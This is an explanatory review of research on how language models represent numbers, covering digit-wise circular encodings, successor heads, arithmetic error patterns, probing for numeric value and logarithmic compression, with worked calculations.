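# Digit-by-digit number encoding and successor heads in language models

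## Numbers as tokens, vectors and points on a circle

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a written number such as "375" becomes a vector just as a word does. It is not obvious whether that vector encodes one quantity, three digits, or both.

A value encoding represents a number's size as a single quantity that varies along a direction or a curve, so 375 lies just past 374 and well short of 900. A digit-wise encoding represents the hundreds digit 3, the tens digit 7 and the units digit 5 separately, and the vector need not encode their combined value. A rough value encoding is enough to tell that 375 is smaller than 900, but not to add 375 and 248 correctly, because every digit of the answer has to be right.

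The digit and value encodings are compatible. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Different parts of such a space can carry different information at once, so evidence that a model encodes digits is not by itself evidence against a value encoding.

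### How a number becomes tokens

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network receives only each token's position in that list. Most tokenizers are built with byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes as a kind of compression. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most common neighbouring pair in a large body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A string like 710 may get its own token while 711 does not, because the merges depend on how often each pair appears in that text.

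Developers have since set rules for splitting numbers into tokens. Meta's Llama 3 has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so "375" is one token. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so "375" becomes "3", "7" and "5". Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied Llama 3 8B and chose Mistral 7B as a second model because of this difference. Both rules are in wide use. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have tokens for all strings of up to three digits, while PaLM and the first two generations of Llama split numbers into single digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models also use single digits, and the latest open GPT models still use tokens of up to three digits.

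The main argument for longer tokens is efficiency. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) argues that models need less training data when each digit is a token, but acknowledges that multi-digit tokens shorten the input and output, which saves memory and lets a server answer more queries per second.

Numbers above 999 need several tokens under either rule. With the three-digit rule, Llama 3.1 8B groups digits from the left, as *IGC* (2025) found by inspecting its tokenizer, so 4375 becomes "437" and "5". The 3 that came first in the token "375" is now in the middle of "437", and the place value of a digit at a given position in a token depends on the length of the whole number. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions with numbers of seven to nine digits, once in plain form and once with commas, which force the groups to start from the right.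 Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from the grouping rather than from familiarity with commas.

With one token per digit, the input already splits each number into its digits. Every number that ends in 5 ends in the same token, and the network starts from the same vector for it. One would therefore expect a digit-wise encoding. But the vector at the last token of "375" starts as the vector for "5" alone, so the model still has to bring in information about the 3 and the 7 from earlier positions.

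Llama 3 gets no such help. Its tokens "375" and "475" are two entries in a list, and nothing in the two list positions marks that both numbers end in 75. If the model's vectors for them turn out to share a tens digit and a units digit, training must have put that structure there. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, rest their choice of models on this point: where a vocabulary has multi-digit tokens, digit-wise processing has to be a property of the model's internal structure. It follows that a digit-wise result from Mistral 7B alone would prove rather little, and that the Llama 3 result carries most of the weight. (Size, too, is something Llama 3 has to learn. The list does not tell the network that 475 is the larger number.)

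### From token to prediction

The first step inside the network is a lookup. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model fetches the vector for "375". That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The hidden representation of a token at a given layer is the vector that the model holds for that token at that point. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update for layer ℓ as

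h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′),

where h′ is the sum of the first two terms and the formula leaves out some rescaling. Because every layer adds to a running sum, the literature calls that sum the residual stream. For a number that spans several tokens, Levy and Geva take the hidden representation at the last one.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries between the two matrices are its neurons. An MLP can therefore compute new properties of "375" from the vector it receives, but it has no access to the vectors at other positions.

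Fetching is the job of the attention heads, of which each layer has many. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and these weights fix where it looks. What it writes depends on a different set of numbers, its output-value matrix or OV matrix. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head's output at position i is

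Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV, summed over all positions j up to i,

where a(i,j) is the attention weight and x(j) the vector at position j. In the prompt "375 + 0 =", for instance, the model makes its prediction at the equals sign, so some head has to carry information there from the position of "375".

Elhage and colleagues' central observation is that a head's attention weights and its OV matrix can be analyzed separately. For a given amount of attention to a token, the token's effect on the output depends only on the OV matrix. A researcher can therefore take a head out of context and compute what it would write if it attended only to "Monday".

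After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Since the final hidden vector is a sum of contributions, multiplying a single head's contribution by the unembedding shows which tokens that head promotes.

### Decoding a number and showing that the model uses it

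A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a hidden representation. To probe for the units digit, a researcher collects the vectors for a few hundred numbers, fits a simple map from vector to digit, and tests the map on numbers left out of the fitting. If it predicts their digits correctly, the vectors contain the digit in a form that a simple map can extract. This does not show that the rest of the network also extracts it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this gap between the probe and the original model among the method's main limitations.

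*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that computes a value but doesn't use it to produce its output. The network takes three integers i, j and k and returns their sum. It has three neurons: the first computes i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output copies the second neuron and gives the other two a weight of zero. With inputs 2, 4 and 1, the neurons hold 6, 7 and 1, and setting the first neuron to 100 leaves the output at 7. A probe on the first neuron recovers i + j perfectly for every input, but this doesn't show that the network adds in two steps.

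Trained networks show the same thing less starkly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors for ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, swaps did change the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a probe weights with the features that the model relies on. Removing features common to both changed the model's output substantially more than removing an equal number that only the probe weighted.

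To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. The crudest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with an average or unrelated output and measures how much worse the model performs. A more precise intervention changes only the part of the vector that the probe reads. If a probe finds the tens digit 7 in the vector for 375, researchers can alter that part so that the probe reads 2, let the model continue, and check whether it now answers 325.

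A clear success here is strong evidence. A partial success is harder to interpret because the model may also store the number in another form, a possibility Levy and Geva allow for in their own results. Intervening on a whole vector doesn't establish what the vector represents, either. As the counting study points out, a swap can show that a position matters to the answer without showing whether it holds the count or only an intermediate signal.

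### Digits on a circle

The residue n mod m is the remainder from dividing n by m. Since 375 = 37 × 10 + 5, the residue 375 mod 10 is 5, the units digit. Dropping the units digit leaves 37, and 37 mod 10 is 7, the tens digit. Dropping the 7 leaves 3, the hundreds digit.

Residues wrap around. Counting upward, the units digit goes from 8 to 9 and then to 0, but on a straight line 9 and 0 would lie at opposite ends. On a circle they can be neighbours. The map

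circle(d) = [cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)]

sends the ten digits to ten points at equal angles, 36 degrees apart, and adding 1 to a digit is then always the same turn of 36 degrees, from 9 to 0 as much as from 4 to 5. A digit circle is a plane in the space of hidden representations where the digits 0 to 9 sit in this arrangement. Levy and Geva state the map for any base b, with b in place of 10, which lets them ask whether base ten is special.

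The map represents 375 as three points, one on each of three circles. The hundreds digit 3 lies at 3 × 36 = 108 degrees, with coordinates of about (−0.31, 0.95). The tens digit 7 lies at 252 degrees, or about (−0.31, −0.95), and the units digit 5 at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). The digits 3 and 7 have the same cosine, so the sine is also needed to tell all ten digits apart. The six coordinates uniquely identify each whole number from 0 to 999.

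The distance between two numbers in this arrangement depends on their digits rather than on how far apart their values are. The numbers 379 and 380 are adjacent in value but differ in two digits, while 375 and 475 are 100 apart in value but differ by only one step in one digit. The table gives the straight-line distances between the six-coordinate points, assuming three circles of radius 1. A trained model may have circles of different sizes, so these distances illustrate the geometry and are not measurements of Llama 3.

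| Pair | Difference in value | Steps around the circles | Distance between the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 and 376 | 1 | units: 1 | 0.62 |
| 375 and 475 | 100 | hundreds: 1 | 0.62 |
| 379 and 380 | 1 | tens: 1, units: 1 | 0.87 |
| 399 and 400 | 1 | hundreds: 1, tens: 1, units: 1 | 1.07 |
| 370 and 375 | 5 | units: 5 | 2.00 |

On the circles, 375 is as close to 475 as it is to 376. It is farther from 370, because 0 and 5 are on opposite sides of the units circle. Going from 399 to 400 changes all three digits, although the value rises by only 1. Because the digits are stored separately, a turn of 36 degrees on the units circle takes the units digit from 9 to 0 without changing the tens digit, so a model that adds on such circles needs some other way to carry.

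Two findings suggest that language models hold numbers partly in this form. Levy and Geva (2025) report that the hidden representations of numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B contain a separate circle for each decimal digit, which probes can read with high accuracy. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identify attention heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "14" into "15". These heads draw partly on features for the item's position modulo 10.

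## What arithmetic mistakes suggest about number storage

The digit-wise hypothesis began with models' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Researchers can collect these errors easily and without access to a model's internals. But an error appears only at the end of a computation, so the fault may lie in how the model stored the numbers, how it combined them or how it produced the answer.

### Errors in long sums

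Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 addition problems, each with seven operands and a sum below 1,000. The model gets sums of seven two-digit numbers right only about half the time. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across problems with four to eight operands, about 80% of errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the units digit.

The paper's example is 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. A model that gets this sum wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834, even though 834 is off by only 1.

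With a value encoding, the model would instead store each operand as a position on a line, add the positions and convert the total back into a token. Small inaccuracies would spread its answers in a bell curve around the correct answer, 833. The most common errors would be 832 and 834, 823 would be rarer, and 633 would hardly ever occur. However wide the curve, at most about one wrong answer in ten would be off by a multiple of 10, because only one whole number in ten is a multiple of 10. Llama 3 8B's errors clearly do not fit this pattern.

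If a model encodes each digit separately, it can get one digit wrong and the others right, and the size of the error depends on that digit's place. Levy and Geva suggest that a model might store numbers this way because small inaccuracies are less likely to change the result. If numbers were stored as points on a line, an inaccuracy of 1% would turn 120 into 121, but the same inaccuracy would be too small to turn one digit into another.

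They repeated the addition test on GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, with more operands because it rarely failed on shorter sums. The paper's main text gives the number of operands as 20, but the appendix and the caption of the error histogram both give 15, so 15 is more likely. Most of GPT-4o's errors were again multiples of 10, and problems with longer numbers also produced errors in multiples of 100 and 1,000.

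### Comparing two numbers

In the second study, Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in exactly one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Gap in value | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 to 9 | 4,232 | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 10 to 90 | 4,351 | 140 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 100 to 900 | 4,054 | 356 | 8% |

Levy and Geva describe the errors as roughly equal across the three digits, but the rate for hundreds is more than twice the rate for tens. Errors were most common in the hundreds digit, the opposite of what we would expect if the model compared two noisy positions on a line. A gap of 300 would then be far easier to judge than a gap of 3, so errors would be rarest in the hundreds. The same would be true on a compressed scale, on which large numbers crowd together, because changing the hundreds digit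 still moves a number farther than changing its units digit.

This is better evidence about storage than the addition study, because a comparison involves no carrying and the model only has to repeat one of two numbers from the prompt. However, a tendency to favour whichever number comes first, or last, would cause errors at every distance for reasons unrelated to how the model stores numbers.

Size may still play a part in comparisons despite this result. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 for the distance effect, a finding from psychology that people compare two quantities more easily when they are farther apart. GPT-3's confidence generally rose with the distance between the numbers. Confidence is a finer measure than the number of wrong answers, so it could reflect a rough encoding of value that rarely determines the answer.

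### Judgments of similarity

A string such as "911" can stand for a quantity or for a sequence of characters. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) used a method from cognitive science to measure how much each reading contributes to a model's judgments. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1, rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then checked how well two kinds of distance predicted the ratings.

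String distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. For numerical distance they used

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

with a tiny constant added to x and y so that the formula also works at zero. This comes to 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, so the same gap counts for less between large numbers. The numbers 375 and 475 have a string distance of 1 and a numerical distance of 0.21. For 399 and 400 the string distance is 3, the maximum for three-digit numbers, and the numerical distance is only 0.0025.

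Marjieh and colleagues also varied the context by wrapping each number in int() in one condition, which marks a whole number in programming languages such as Python, and in str() in another, which marks text. The table gives the share of variance in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the six models.

| Context | Numerical distance alone | String distance alone | Both together |
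|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

Numbers close in value often share their leading digits, so the two distances overlap and the first two columns add up to more than the third. The extra contribution of string distance is therefore the gap between the first column and the third, which is about 12 percentage points for plain numbers, 8 with int() and 21 with str(). Context changes how much each distance contributes, but the string still has an influence even when int() explicitly labels the numbers as integers.

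These averages combine models with very different results. For plain numbers, numerical distance alone explained about 78% of the variance for Llama 3.1 70B, and string distance 11%. For GPT-4o, numerical distance explained 43% and string distance 36%.

It is less clear how much this reveals about storage. The question "how similar?" has no right answer, and a model that stored values perfectly could still rate numbers as more similar when they share digits. String distance is also a poor stand-in for distance on a digit circle, since by string distance 3 is as far from 4 as it is from 8. The ratings fit a digit-wise encoding combined with rough information about size, but they would also fit a model that represents only how each number is spelled.

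Marjieh and colleagues therefore added a task with a right answer. The model must choose which of two test tubes is closer to a target concentration, for example 685 or 791 parts per million when the target is 785. The wrong tube always shares more digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of the three-digit cases and 47% of the five-digit cases, while GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%. Llama's error rates are hard to interpret because random guessing would give 50%, and the design cannot distinguish errors caused by shared digits from random errors. A control in which both tubes share equally many digits with the target would help separate the two.

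### Carries

Addition involves carrying, which can cause single-digit errors that don't arise in comparison. In Levy and Geva's example, the units add up to 2 + 8 + 4 + 9 = 23, so the answer ends in 3 and 2 carries over. The tens add up to 11, or 13 with the carry, which gives another 3 and a carry of 1. The hundreds add up to 7, or 8 with the carry, so the correct answer is 833. A model that carried 1 instead of 2 from the units would answer 823. This is one of the two typical errors that Levy and Geva name, and it could happen even if the model stored the operands perfectly. A lost carry can't explain the other error, 633, because the hundreds digits alone add up to 7.

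Carries also weaken the argument about noise. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes one digit at a time, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a column's carry potential as the total of everything to its right, measured in units of that column. It is 2.3 for the tens column of 833 and 1.33 for the hundreds column. Dropping the fraction gives the correct carry. They propose that the model estimates this potential with bell-shaped noise and then rounds down, so mistakes should be most common where the potential is close to a whole number.

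Most errors were digits off by one, and the predicted curve, with noise of about 0.05, explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. With that much noise, the model often gets the digit wrong when the potential is 2.03, but not when it is 2.3. The researchers also recalculated each digit from the column sum and carry that their probes found in the last layer. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Using the true carry raised the figure to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

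Smooth noise in a model's continuous estimate of a carry can therefore produce an error of exactly 10 or 100. Such errors look digit-wise even though the model uses a continuous quantity internally. The bell curve around 833 follows only if the model adds the operands as whole values and converts the total in one step.

Carries matter in much larger models too. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. They looked for "close carry" errors, where the first wrong digit is too high by 1 next to a column that adds up to 9, or too low by 1 next to a column that adds up to 10. If wrong digits were unrelated to carries, only about one in ten off-by-one errors would meet this condition, but most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors.

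Most mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments, in which the model shifts one operand by one or more places before adding. A shift changes many digits at once, so the answer isn't close to the correct one in value or as a string. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted an operand by three places, which matches their three-digit tokens, while the Gemini models most often shifted it by one. Bie and colleagues suspect that tokenization contributes to the errors. Because these mistakes involve the position of digits in a long number, they reveal little about how a model stores a number like 375.

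*Close enough?* (2026) tested multiplication in small Qwen3.5 models and found that accuracy generally fell as the amount to carry grew, but that the errors did not follow the off-by-one pattern known from addition, especially in the tens column. The carry potential in multiplication can reach 17 even with two-digit factors, compared with at most 3 when three numbers are added.

### Writing and computing digits separately

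A model that writes one digit at a time has to write the hundreds digit before the tens and units. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models handle this by looking one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 4 + 5 = 9, which carries only if the units do, so looking at the tens alone can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which both write one digit at a time, failed mainly in such cases.

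The guess is needed more often when there are more operands. With two operands, only one of the 19 possible column sums leaves the carry undetermined. With four operands, 9 of 37 do, and the same rule gives 36 of 64 for the seven operands in Levy and Geva's test.

Writing from left to right cannot have caused the error there, however, because Llama 3 8B produces any answer below 1,000 as a single token and so never writes one digit before the others. The problem does arise with longer answers. When Llama 3 8B added six-digit numbers and wrote the result as two tokens, Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply if the carry came from more than one column away.

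A model may compute the digits of an answer separately even when the whole answer is one token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues identified largely distinct groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds of a result. They then copied one group's activity from one sum into another. For example, if the units group's activity comes from 261 + 512 = 773 and everything else comes from 347 + 231 = 578, the answer should be 573. On addition problems, these swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. A fault in one of these groups would make a single digit wrong, however the model had encoded the operands.

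### Telling the explanations apart

The sizes of the errors in long sums would help show how a model stores digits. A carry that is wrong by 1 changes the answer by 10 or 100, while a misread digit in an operand can also change it by 20, 50 or 200. If the model places digits on a circle, noise would mostly move a digit to a neighbour, and 0 and 9 are neighbours. Noise should therefore sometimes turn 393 into 303, an error of 90 that a wrong carry, followed through correctly, never produces. Wen and colleagues report that 0 and 9 lie far apart in Qwen3-4B's last layer and that errors rarely replace one with the other. But the model finalises its output in the last layer, so this does not rule out digit circles in earlier layers.

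Sums without carries would better separate storage errors from carrying errors. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Llama 3 8B made no mistakes on 1,000 such additions of two three-digit numbers. Faulty storage should have caused errors there too, so stored digits seem reliable, at least with only two operands. With seven operands, the model has more numbers to keep apart, and using small digits would still avoid carries. If single-digit errors persisted in those sums, carries could not be the cause. For comparisons, presenting every pair in both orders would reveal any preference for one position, and sorting the errors by the gap between the differing digits would show whether 121 is harder to tell from 131 than from 191.

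## Probing for the whole value of a number

An arithmetic mistake shows up only in the answer, but a probe can examine the vector for a number before the model has finished calculating with it. The simplest test for a value encoding is a scalar probe, which converts the hidden representation h into a single estimate:

estimate = w · h + b.

The list w contains one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights that minimise the squared errors, and they can train the probe to predict either the number n or its logarithm. If the probe succeeds, its estimate increases when h moves in the direction w, as it would if the model encoded the value along a straight line.

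Papers usually score such a probe by the correlation between its estimates and the true values, or by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values).

An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time, and an R² of 1 means it makes no errors. R² measures errors against the spread of the whole range of numbers, so a probe can score close to 1 without getting any number exactly right.

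### Early probes

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran this test on word2vec and GloVe, which assign each word one fixed vector, and on ELMo and BERT, two early language models. They trained a probe on a random 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the rest. For 0 to 999, the linear probe's typical error was 22 for ELMo, 23 for GloVe, 29 for word2vec and 64 for BERT, compared with 275 for random vectors. The integers in that range have a standard deviation of 289, so R² is about 0.99 for the first three and 0.95 for BERT.

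A successful value probe may prove little, because it may be adding up the digits itself. One of their baselines was a network with random, untrained weights that reads a number character by character. A three-layer probe fitted to its output had a typical error of 9.7, lower than the 13.8 for the same kind of probe on GloVe. The untrained network had learned nothing about quantity, but its output preserved enough about the digits and their positions for the probe to learn how much each digit contributed to the value.

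The probes also failed outside their training range. They were trained on numbers from −500 to 500. For larger numbers, the estimates from BERT's vectors mostly stayed near 500, while those from word2vec's vectors fell as the numbers rose.

### The addition study

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025), first released in 2024 as *Language Models Know the Value of Numbers*, is the best-known test on modern models. The researchers tested LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which all use one token per digit. They wrote 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each operand length from two to ten digits, with both operands the same length. They probed for each operand at its last token and for the model's answer at the end of the prompt. Because the numbers ran into the billions, they trained the probes to predict log₂(n).

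Correlation and R², which the paper plots as curves but does not tabulate, were high at every layer, including the first. But at every layer, fewer than half of the estimates came within 1% of the true number. Even an estimate within 1% of five billion could be off by as much as 50 million.

A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 256 neurons, did no better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoding is linear or nearly linear. However, training a probe to predict log₂(n) barely penalizes errors in the last digits. Changing 50,000 to 50,009 raises the logarithm by less than 0.0003, so a probe that gives the same output for both numbers adds almost no error.

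The same gap between correlation and accuracy appeared when probes estimated the value of the digits read so far, such as 123 at the token "3" in 12345678. As the models read more digits, the share of estimates within 1% of the true value fell sharply, while the correlation hardly changed.

The length of the numbers may account for much of the correlation. The author's own calculation assumes that all lengths from two to ten digits are equally common and that numbers are spread evenly within each length. Under these assumptions, a probe using only the number of digits would reach an R² of 0.990 for log₂(n), with a correlation of 0.995. It would predict about 475 for every three-digit number and come within 1% of the true value only about once in a hundred tries.

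Probes on the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B gave similar estimates for numbers of the same length. This explains how R² could be high before the model had done much processing. By layer 10, the estimates were close to the true values. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number of the same length that did not appear in the prompt. The probes for the actual operands did consistently better, so the vectors contained information beyond the number's length.

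### Pushing the value up

To test whether Mistral-7B uses the direction the probe found, Zhu and colleagues gave it sums of four-digit numbers and added a vector in that direction at six consecutive layers. They counted any answer larger than the original as a success. Adding the vector at layers 14 to 19 worked best, succeeding 73% of the time, far more often than a control that only lengthened the hidden vector. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515.

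This is evidence that the direction influences the answer, but the test counted a change of any size as a success. A disturbance that changed every answer at random would raise about half of them. When the researchers tried to shift the encoded value by a chosen amount, the model kept giving its original answer. Levy and Geva adapted the method to make Llama 3 8B output a specific number, and it worked less than 1% of the time.

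Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues fits a digit-wise encoding better. They ran Mistral-7B on 5678 + 1234 and replaced the layer-8 vector at one digit of 5678 with the vector from the same position in 9999.

| Digit replaced | Model's answer | Sum that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
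| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

A probe could estimate the value of the whole number from the vector at the last 9 of 9999, but copying that vector changed only the last digit of the operand. The model evidently took the other digits from their own positions, so it did not use the whole value that the probe could decode. This is only one worked example, in a model whose tokens already separate the digits.

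### Why a high R² allows wrong numbers

Another calculation, also the author's own, uses a smaller range. It assumes that the numbers 0 to 1999 are equally common, that the probe predicts n directly, and that its errors follow a bell curve of the same width everywhere. The standard deviation of these numbers is about 577. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.01, or one tenth, of the standard deviation, which is about 58. Rounding gives the right integer only when the error is smaller than 0.5.

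| R² | Typical error | Right integer after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 58 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 18 | 2.2% |
| 0.9999 | 5.8 | 6.9% |
| 0.99999 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 0.999999 | 0.58 | 61% |
| 0.99999972 | 0.30 | 90% |

For a probe to get 90% of numbers right, the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², has to fall to about 3 in 10 million. Published R² values rarely have enough decimal places to show whether a probe comes close to this.

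The last digits contribute almost nothing to the variance. A probe that recovered the thousands and hundreds digits perfectly but ignored the last two would have an R² of 0.9975. A probe that ignored only the units digit would reach 0.99998, but rounding its estimate would give the right integer at most one time in ten.

Levy and Geva tried a different whole-value probe on 2,000 numbers. It predicted each number's position on a single circle covering the entire range, with neighbouring numbers 0.18 degrees apart. The probe identified the exact number in less than 1% of cases. Separate probes for the decimal digits recovered the complete number more than 90% of the time, so the vectors did contain enough information to identify it.

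### How much size a digit circle contains

Since a value probe can add up digits, it might seem that digit circles alone could produce the high correlations. They can't, because a linear readout of a circle loses too much. If all ten digits are equally common, the best linear estimate of a digit d from its two coordinates on the circle is

4.5 − cos(36° × d) − 3.08 × sin(36° × d).

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
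|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

A linear readout projects the circle onto a line, so the digits 0 and 4 get the same estimate, and so do 5 and 9. The estimates have a variance of 5.24, while the digits have a variance of 8.25, so the readout explains only about 63% of the variance. This is again the author's own calculation, and it assumes a perfect circle with equal angles and no other information about the digit.

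For numbers from 0 to 999, the limit is the same as for a single digit. The three digits vary independently and the probe adds up three estimates, each with an R² of 0.63, so the R² for the number is also 0.63 and the correlation is 0.80. For numbers from 0 to 1999, the maximum R² rises to 0.91, still well below 0.99, because the thousands digit is always 0 or 1 and a line can fit two points perfectly.

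The correlations in the addition study are harder to interpret, since number length alone could bring R² to 0.99. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) provides a better test. The study gave models pairs such as 580 and 5.7 × 10² and probed for the logarithm of each number. In Mistral-7B, R² exceeded 0.998 and the median error was about 2.3%. If leading digits are equally common, a probe that could read only a number's length and the circle of its leading digit would have a median error of about 20%, again by the author's calculation. Circles for the later digits would reduce this only slightly, so the vectors must contain further information about size.

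A model could carry this further information without encoding the number's whole value, by representing each digit separately in a pattern with more than two dimensions. For instance, if each digit from 0 to 9 had its own direction at each place, a linear probe could multiply every digit by its place value and add the results to recover n exactly.

There is some evidence for such extra structure. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that a model's vectors have linear directions for both a number's size and its parity (whether it is odd or even). Odd and even digits alternate around a digit circle, so a linear readout of the circle can't separate them, and a linear direction for parity requires something besides the circle.

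### Compressed number lines

Even if a model has a direction for size, numbers may not be evenly spaced along it. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. The word "linearly" in the title of the addition study describes the probe, a linear map whose target was a logarithm, so it is consistent with such a scale.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for compression using a method that was not given the number belonging to each vector. They had models copy numbers close to successive powers of ten and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most. They then estimated how the gap between neighbouring groups changed with each power of ten. The ratio of each gap to the previous one is about 10 if spacing is proportional to value,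 1 if it is logarithmic, and below 1 if the compression is even stronger.

They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), a linear method that does use the true numbers to choose its direction.

| Model | Ratio of gaps, PCA | Ratio of gaps, PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
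| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, all six ratios are much closer to 1 than to 10. With PLS, they are all higher, and Mistral-7B's rises from a nearly logarithmic value to above 10, although that estimate is very uncertain. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that a supervised probe distorts the spacing because it searches for a direction that matches its target. Scalar probes in general have this problem. Probes trained on n and on log n can both succeed with the same vectors, so success with one target doesn't show which scale the model uses.

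The PCA results also have weaknesses. The main direction accounted for only 31% to 60% of the variation in the vectors, and in Llama-3.1-8B it ordered the numbers only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.41. To control for length, the researchers tested random strings of letters as long as the numbers' token sequences, ranking them as though letters were digits. The rank correlation was 0.89 for letters and 0.96 for numbers in Mistral-7B, and 0.89 and 0.94 in Pythia-2.8B. Length could therefore again explain much of the ordering in these two models, but not in LLaMA-2-7B, where the correlations were 0.45 and 0.97.

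Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between vectors rather than looking for one direction. In human perception, Weber's law says that the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size, as a logarithmic scale would produce. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct added later. Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five different sentences, averaged the vectors for each number, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. Cacioli then tested whether these distances followed differences in the numbers' values or in their logarithms.

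The logarithm fitted better at every layer in the second half of each network. In the best-fitting layers of the Llama model, it explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, while differences in value explained 14% to 32%. Cacioli acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth forms of compression. One proposed explanation is that models benefit from separating small numbers more finely because they are much more common in text. Larger integers were much less frequent in 500,000 web documents, but Cacioli did not train models on different data to test the link.

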